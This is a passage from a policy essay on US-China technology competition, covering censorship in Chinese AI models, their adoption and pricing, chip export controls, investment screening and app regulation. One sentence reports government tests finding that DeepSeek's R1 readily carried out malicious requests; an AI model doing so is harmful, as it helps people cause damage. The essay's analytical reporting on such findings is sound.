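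Many companies don't try to remove the censorship. Nvidia hosted a version of DeepSeek that described Taiwan's return to China as "an unstoppable historical trend", and told customers that any adjustments were up to them. An Indian company offered an unaltered DeepSeek as the country's first "sovereign" AI, even though the model's answers suggested that Himalayan territory claimed by India was Chinese. Another Indian company, Ola, appears to have changed the censorship to suit local politics. Its version of R1 answered questions about China that the original refused, but declined questions critical of Narendra Modi's government. As with surveillance systems, the outcome depends partly on how much control the buyer wants.

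### Why censorship has not stopped adoption

In 2023 many observers expected censorship to hold Chinese models back. The search company Baidu launched its chatbot, Ernie Bot, with recorded demonstrations, and testers soon found that it avoided sensitive questions. Xu Chenggang, a China scholar at Stanford, predicted that censorship would probably keep Chinese models from approaching ChatGPT's level. Less than two years later, DeepSeek nearly matched the best American models. Gorman thought in 2021 that control and innovation might conflict, but for language models the conflict has so far been mild.

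Censorship has not put off many customers either. Carl Franzen, executive editor of the technology website VentureBeat, told ChinaFile that businesses use AI for questions like "Where is my order?", which censorship does not affect. On Reddit, DeepSeek users told others to stop asking about Tiananmen because they were slowing down the servers.

Gorman never claimed that people would avoid censored models, and by her own standard their popularity makes the problem bigger. In early 2025, she told NBC News that the national security threat from RedNote, a Chinese social media app, was "proportional to the size of the user base." But the number of users is a poor guide to an AI model's political influence. A programmer who has Qwen fix a sorting function is exposed to almost no propaganda, whereas a student who asks it about modern Chinese history could be exposed to a lot.

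Some business questions also have a political side. Cyril Gorlla, CTGT's chief executive, said that financial firms worry about how a model derived from a Chinese one would describe risk in China's property sector. Yaqiu Wang of the University of Chicago argues more broadly that political censorship affects the training data and so makes a model less reliable on other subjects too. This is plausible, but the tests described here can't confirm it because they concentrate on political questions.

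Defenders of Chinese models also point out that American companies restrict their chatbots. Wang calls this a false equivalence because American restrictions are mostly about safety and people can argue against them in public, while nobody can appeal a Chinese state order. Gorman similarly distinguishes American platforms from those that answer to the Party. Midjourney's block on Xi complicates that distinction, since an American company chose it freely and the effect on users was much the same.

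### Capability and use in late 2026

In 2023 Gorman described China as a fast follower in most fields. Early in 2025 she told Australia's ABC News that China was "either a global leader or close follower" in almost all of the ten industries covered by its Made in China 2025 industrial plan. For AI models, "close follower" is still about right at the end of 2026. The best Chinese models are some months behind the best American ones, but they lead among models that anyone can download.

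At times the gap has looked smaller. In July 2026 the Beijing company Moonshot released Kimi K3, then the world's largest open model at 2.8 trillion parameters. According to The Information, it topped a coding leaderboard run by the testing company Arena, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Arena's chief executive said the result challenged the view that Chinese developers advance simply by distilling American models. But one leaderboard is a narrow measure, and both American companies have since released stronger models.

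Price is the clearer Chinese advantage. In July, Fortune (2026) reported that a million tokens of output, or roughly 750,000 words, cost $50 with Anthropic's Fable, $15 with Kimi K3 and about $0.87 with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Airbnb has used Qwen for customer service, and the coding company Cursor built one of its own models on Kimi. The chief executive of Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, said the company had halved its AI spending by moving more of its employees to Chinese models.

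Estimates of how widely Chinese models are used depend on the measure. Fedasiuk writes that their share of global AI workloads rose from 1% in late 2024 to 30% at the end of 2025, and that people have downloaded Qwen models more than 700 million times. The 30% figure is probably too high worldwide. Very similar numbers appear in traffic data from OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers choose among competing models, and that data excludes people who use ChatGPT directly. Business spending shows a much smaller shift. Fortune (2026) reported in August that 6.1% of the American companies buying AI through the payments firm Ramp were paying for platforms that offer open and Chinese models, up from 4.5% in January. Some of those companies will have used only American open models, and most spending still went to Anthropic and OpenAI.

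Much of the reassurance about censorship depends on Chinese companies continuing to give their models away. Fedasiuk argued in *The Looming Closure of China's AI Frontier* (October 2026) that the most powerful models are unlikely to remain free to download. If he is right, people who want the best Chinese models will have to use them through their makers' own services. They won't be able to retrain the models, and their questions will go to companies that answer to Beijing.

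## The policies she recommends

Washington has several ways to restrict business with companies that answer to Beijing, but it designed many of them to stop the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Gorman (2024) called for a new doctrine of "techno-economic statecraft" in *Written Testimony Before the Senate Committee on Banking, Housing, and Urban Affairs*. By this she means using economic and technological tools, both promotional and defensive, to compete with a rival state. The defensive tools she lists include export controls, sanctions, investment screening, tariffs and the prosecution of people who steal trade secrets.

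She also wants the United States to go beyond staying ahead of China and impede its progress in a few technologies that multiply a country's power in other fields. The doctrine is supposed to combine promotion with protection, but nearly all of her 2024 proposals are protective.

### Why the old controls no longer fit

Cold War officials mainly had to keep dual-use goods in civilian hands. With nuclear fuel, they could use the enrichment level to distinguish civilian from military use, and a country needed a long time to turn a civilian program into a weapon. Gorman gives three reasons why this approach fails for AI, quantum computing and biotechnology.

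AI, quantum computing and biotechnology have no clear line between civilian and military use. A quantum computer that transforms chemistry could also break the encryption that protects messages to submarines, and techniques for designing cancer treatments could produce a pandemic pathogen. Gorman compares AI to the internal combustion engine, for which nobody could set a dual-use threshold. American chip controls set thresholds by chip speed, so they block harmless sales along with dangerous ones.

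Another reason is military-civil fusion, which makes a buyer's promise of civilian use hard to trust. The last is that some of the harm is not military. Gorman lists human rights abuses, autocratic values built into technology, and dependence on Chinese supply chains. American practice had already begun to change on human rights in 2019, when the Commerce Department put Hikvision and other surveillance companies on its Entity List, a register of foreign buyers that need a special licence, because of abuses in Xinjiang. Dependence is a much looser test, since a government could use it to justify restricting almost any Chinese product.

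### Why chips are the easiest part to control

Gorman divides AI into three inputs: training data, algorithms, and computing power. She considers computing hardware the easiest to control. Anyone can copy a dataset or read about an algorithm in a published paper, but only a few companies can make advanced chips, and they depend on machines from even fewer suppliers.

The controls of October 2022 used that bottleneck. They restricted China's access to the most advanced chips and to the tools for making them, and limited the help that Americans could give Chinese chip makers. They also covered some foreign-made products that depend on American technology. Gorman approved of the breadth of these rules but named three gaps:

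- Chinese companies could rent equivalent computing power through the cloud, which she called a "glaring loophole".
- Smuggling networks could get around the rules.
- Some allies had not joined. The Netherlands and Japan adopted similar controls, but Germany had not, although the German companies Zeiss and Trumpf supply the Dutch firm ASML, which makes the most advanced chip-printing machines.

Congress has since shown growing interest in limiting remote access to advanced chips through the cloud, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape*. In January 2026, the House of Representatives passed a bill to limit such access.

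### The dispute over DeepSeek

Gorman warned in 2024 that new advances might make a focus on hardware insufficient. That December, DeepSeek reported that it had trained a model at about the level of GPT-4 for just $5.6 million, a figure that, according to RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025), challenged assumptions about what advanced AI requires. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) agreed with critics of the controls, concluding that Chinese engineers were learning to do more with less because chips were scarce, so the controls might be speeding up China's progress while reducing American companies' sales.

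Lennart Heim, then a researcher at RAND, gave the fullest reply on the Just Security podcast in early 2025. He pointed out that the $5.6 million covered only the final training run, not the chips, the researchers' pay or the earlier experiments. He also said DeepSeek's efficiency fitted a long trend, in which developers need less computing power each year to reach a given level of performance. Heim argued that computing power remains an advantage because the same trend that lets more people match last year's capabilities also lets a company with more chips build something better.

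Heim added that the controls had not had much time to work. DeepSeek had 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips before any controls began. The 2022 rules set some limits badly, and for about a year Chinese companies could legally buy chips that Nvidia had adapted to stay within them. He expected the chip shortage to affect any single model less than the number of experiments a company could run and users it could serve. Soon after R1's release, DeepSeek stopped accepting new users without a Chinese phone number. Heim read this as a sign that it was short of chips, though DeepSeek blamed cyberattacks.

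This is a good answer to the claim that one cheap model proves controls fail. It is weaker evidence that controls work, because almost any Chinese model is compatible with it. The developer may have used old chips, smuggled chips or better methods. Heim's prediction about serving users is easier to check, and the evidence since then is mixed. American companies spend far more on computing, but Chinese developers have reached users worldwide partly by releasing open-weight models, which customers can run on American chips, and controls on sales to China do little to limit this.

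### When rivals pick up the sales

American industry groups object that if the United States alone restricts a product, a foreign competitor can sell China something similar, so American firms lose money while China loses little. Gorman largely agrees. She told the Senate that unilateral controls risk the country "shooting itself in the foot", and that the danger depends on how much of the market American firms hold. She argues that allies must therefore adopt the same controls.

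Her model is FIRRMA, a 2018 law that strengthened American screening of foreign investment. It created a formal process for sharing information with allies, and the Treasury helped them build their own screening systems. Countries with strong enough systems could get lighter review of their investments in the United States. The number of EU members that screened investment rose from 11 in 2017 to 21 in October 2023, and Gorman calls the effort "a resounding success", though an incomplete one. American help was probably only part of the reason, because Chinese takeovers such as the 2016 purchase of the German robot maker Kuka had already alarmed European governments. Export controls also require a greater sacrifice from an ally than investment screening, which blocks only an occasional buyer. ASML, for example, made more than a third of its sales in China in 2024.

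Allied agreement also can't stop Chinese companies from replacing foreign suppliers. If Nvidia leaves the Chinese market, Huawei can take its customers, whatever the Dutch or Japanese government decides. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* reports the concern that controls encourage China to develop its own technology, but notes that the Chinese government was already seeking self-reliance. Controls may have sped up that effort, but lifting them probably wouldn't end it.

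Gorman wanted Washington and its European allies to exchange information on outbound investment screening and to cover the same sectors. In such screening, a government reviews or prohibits its own investors' funding of sensitive foreign technology. At a minimum, she would bar private investment in companies on the Entity List and on a Treasury list of Chinese military-industrial companies. She noted that defining AI had been one of the hardest parts of the Treasury's draft rules. Another problem was that a ban limited to "exclusive or primary" military uses would be easy to evade, since a company could do military work as a sideline.

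The United States has adopted much of this proposal. Treasury rules on investment in Chinese AI, chips and quantum technology took effect in January 2025, and Congress put outbound screening into law that December. Europe has been more cautious. In January 2025 the European Commission issued a nonbinding recommendation that member states review their investors' deals in the same three fields.

She also asked the United States and its allies to create a new export control regime that takes human rights abuses into account. The Wassenaar Arrangement, which coordinates controls on conventional arms and dual-use goods, works by consensus, so Russia, as a member, can block decisions. In September 2024 the Commerce Department partly avoided this problem by waiving some licence requirements for countries with equivalent controls on quantum and chip-making technology. This helps allies coordinate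 without Russia's consent but has little to do with human rights. A code of conduct that more than 20 governments endorsed in 2023 does address human rights, but it is voluntary.

Gorman saw the US-EU Trade and Technology Council as the place for much of this coordination. She wanted Congress to give it a budget line for five to ten years to protect it from "changing political winds". Critics said the council was slow and lacked binding power. Gorman replied in 2023 that such bodies need time to build trust, and that the EU and India had already copied the model. The council's ministers met in April 2024, but after Donald Trump returned to office in 2025, the two sides negotiated mainly over tariffs. A budget line might have kept the staff in place, but the council would still have needed Trump's support.

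### American chip sales to China

US chip policy has since become less predictable. David Feith of the Hudson Institute told Congress in June 2026 that the administration began by tightening controls. In April 2025 it blocked sales of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for China that works well for running AI models at scale. By August it had changed course, and Nvidia and its competitor AMD agreed to give the government 15% of their Chinese sales in return for export licences, according to Fortune (2025). Jennifer Lind, a political scientist at Dartmouth, told the magazine that "political whim" was driving decisions that should depend on Chinese military power.

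The deal also undercut Gorman's approach to allies. Elly Rostoum of the Center for European Policy Analysis asked why Europeans should give up sales of chip-making machines if Washington was willing to sell licences. The administration's July 2025 AI plan had called for pressing allies to match American controls instead of taking the business American firms lost. Feith said in June 2026 that this had not yet happened.

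In December 2025 Trump went further and allowed sales of the H200, an older but still powerful chip. Semafor's *Trump says Nvidia can sell powerful H200 AI chips to China* reports that some White House officials thought the failure of H20 exports had helped Nvidia's Chinese competitors, and hoped a better chip would win back customers and keep the industry building on American products. This is the same objection about lost sales, except that the rival is Huawei rather than a company from an allied country.

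The strength of her case on chip policy depends partly on how fast AI will advance. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right* cites an argument by Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, and Tal Feldman that chip policy depends on whether AI will soon accelerate toward superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. If it will, even a short lead could be decisive, but if progress levels off, market share matters more. Sullivan himself opposed the H200 decision, calling it "nuts".

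Reuters' *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026) reported that Washington had approved the sale of close to 900,000 chips by November 2026. The four buyers that a congressional committee singled out were all on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military companies. The Pentagon added some buyers to the list only after they had received their licences. Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026) names the four as Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and BYD, and adds that companies had sought permission for 3.4 million chips. All four are better known for consumer products, so their presence on the list illustrates how little an export official can learn from a company's ordinary business.

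It is unclear how many of the approved chips reached China. Betz (2026), in *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval*, reported that Nvidia had stopped shipping the licensed chips after selling $2.4 billion worth in its latest quarter. Blackwell chips, which are more advanced than the H200, were still off limits when Feith testified in June.

Gorman's 2024 proposals don't cover talks with China about AI safety. Her colleague Dylan Welch argued before the Trump-Xi summit of September 2026, in the German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety*, that talks could lay the foundation for more serious coordination later, even if they achieved little at first. By November the two governments were moving ahead with a formal AI dialogue and an emergency channel for reporting incidents, according to Brookings' *What is next for the US-China AI safety dialogue?*

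### Better analysis and enforcement

Gorman thinks the government often lacks the information to choose its controls well. She proposed a National Technology Competitiveness Analysis Center, possibly in the Commerce Department, with experts from the national laboratories, the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies. It would forecast important technologies, find supply bottlenecks, and estimate how soon China could make a restricted product itself. It would also run economic war games in which one team chooses measures and another works out China's response.

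The H20 shows why this might help. After Washington reopened sales of the chip in 2025, Beijing discouraged Chinese companies from buying it, a response that a war game could have explored in advance. Three senators, including Gorman's former boss Mark Warner, had proposed a similar analysis office in 2023. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation has since taken on a narrower part of the job, testing Chinese models. It ran the tests that found R1 readily carried out malicious requests.

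Enforcement falls to the department's Bureau of Industry and Security. Gorman asked Congress to give the bureau the $31 million increase it had requested for 2024, plus $14 million for needs the request left out. Nearly $17 million of the requested increase would only have covered inflation, leaving a real gain of about $28 million. Congress kept the bureau's budget at about $191 million that year and raised it to about $235 million in January 2026. Much of the new money may go to new work. In Reuters' *Trump's greenlight for Nvidia AI chips to China draws fire from lawmakers*, former officials said the H200 rules would add a sizeable workload and rely on Chinese buyers to be truthful about their customers.

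She also wanted the bureau to have better software. A company on the Entity List can set up a subsidiary under a new name, and an analyst may take months to connect the two. Programs that link ownership records, shipping data and Chinese-language sources could flag the new company much sooner. In September 2025 the bureau adopted a simpler remedy, a rule that automatically covered any company at least half owned by listed firms. Within weeks Washington agreed to suspend the rule for a year as part of a trade truce with Beijing, which better software would not have prevented.

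Gorman's last suggestion for enforcement was to build location tags into controlled hardware. A chip could, for example, exchange signals with servers in known places. Because no signal travels faster than light, a quick reply proves that the chip is nearby. The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require some form of location checking, and by that December Nvidia had built optional software for it. A tag can show that someone has moved a chip to Shenzhen, but not who is renting it through the cloud. Tags may also put off legitimate customers. In July 2025, Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over fears that its H20 chip contained tracking features.

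### TikTok, RedNote and a general rule for apps

Gorman told the Senate that "TikTok and Huawei are not one-offs." She wanted Congress to pass a risk-based framework for foreign internet platforms, and the United States to develop similar rules with allies. Under such a framework, the government would assess every app by the same criteria, such as who controls it, where its data goes and how many people use it, and base its response on the risk.

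Three months later, Congress passed a law meant to reduce Beijing's influence, which required ByteDance to sell TikTok or see it banned. As the deadline approached in January 2025, about three million Americans joined the Chinese app RedNote, according to Citizen Lab's *Network Security Issues in RedNote* (2025). Angela Zhang, a law professor at the University of Southern California, explained in NBC New York's *Chinese TikTok alternative RedNote could pose greater security risks, experts say* that this was a step backward because RedNote was more exposed to Beijing. RedNote kept its data in China, where the government scrutinized its algorithms, while TikTok kept its user data outside China and the American company Oracle examined its algorithms.

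Gorman doubted that RedNote would match TikTok's success, and its surge in American users was brief. This supports her view that the response should depend on an app's size, because permanently banning every app that Americans try for a week would be excessive. Citizen Lab found security flaws in RedNote that standard encryption could fix. A general security rule could have required any app to make that fix, without proof of what Beijing intended.

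The TikTok law did contain part of a framework. Jennifer Huddleston of the libertarian Cato Institute points out in Harvard University's *What would the Founding Fathers think of TikTok* (2026) that the government could apply the law to other companies. The president can designate other large apps controlled by China or another foreign adversary, but the law then allows only a sale or a ban, not smaller remedies such as an outside audit or limits on where a company stores data. Warner was still calling for a "comprehensive and risk-based approach" in January 2025, and Harrell made a similar case that month in *Managing the Risks of China’s Access to U.S. Data* (2025).

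Enforcement was not systematic either. The Supreme Court upheld the law, but Trump declined to enforce it for a year while he arranged a deal. In January 2026 TikTok's American business passed to a new joint venture, in which ByteDance kept just under 20%. Millions of users kept the app, but after the settlement the owners of other Chinese apps had little idea what rules they would face.

Gorman also wants a federal privacy law. She and Cooper Quintin of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told NBC that the lack of one had allowed the risks posed by RedNote. Quintin called the TikTok ban a "knee-jerk reaction", whereas Gorman wants privacy rules alongside special scrutiny of apps from autocratic countries. In 2023 she praised Europe for writing privacy rules that apply to companies from every country. A foreign government may be able to buy Americans' data from a broker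 without owning any app, a problem that such rules address and a ban does not.

Congress acted on that narrower problem in April 2024, when it barred data brokers from selling sensitive information to China and other adversaries. A broader privacy bill stalled in the House that June. Even a strong privacy law would mostly govern what companies collect and share, and would leave ByteDance or any other owner free to decide which videos people see.
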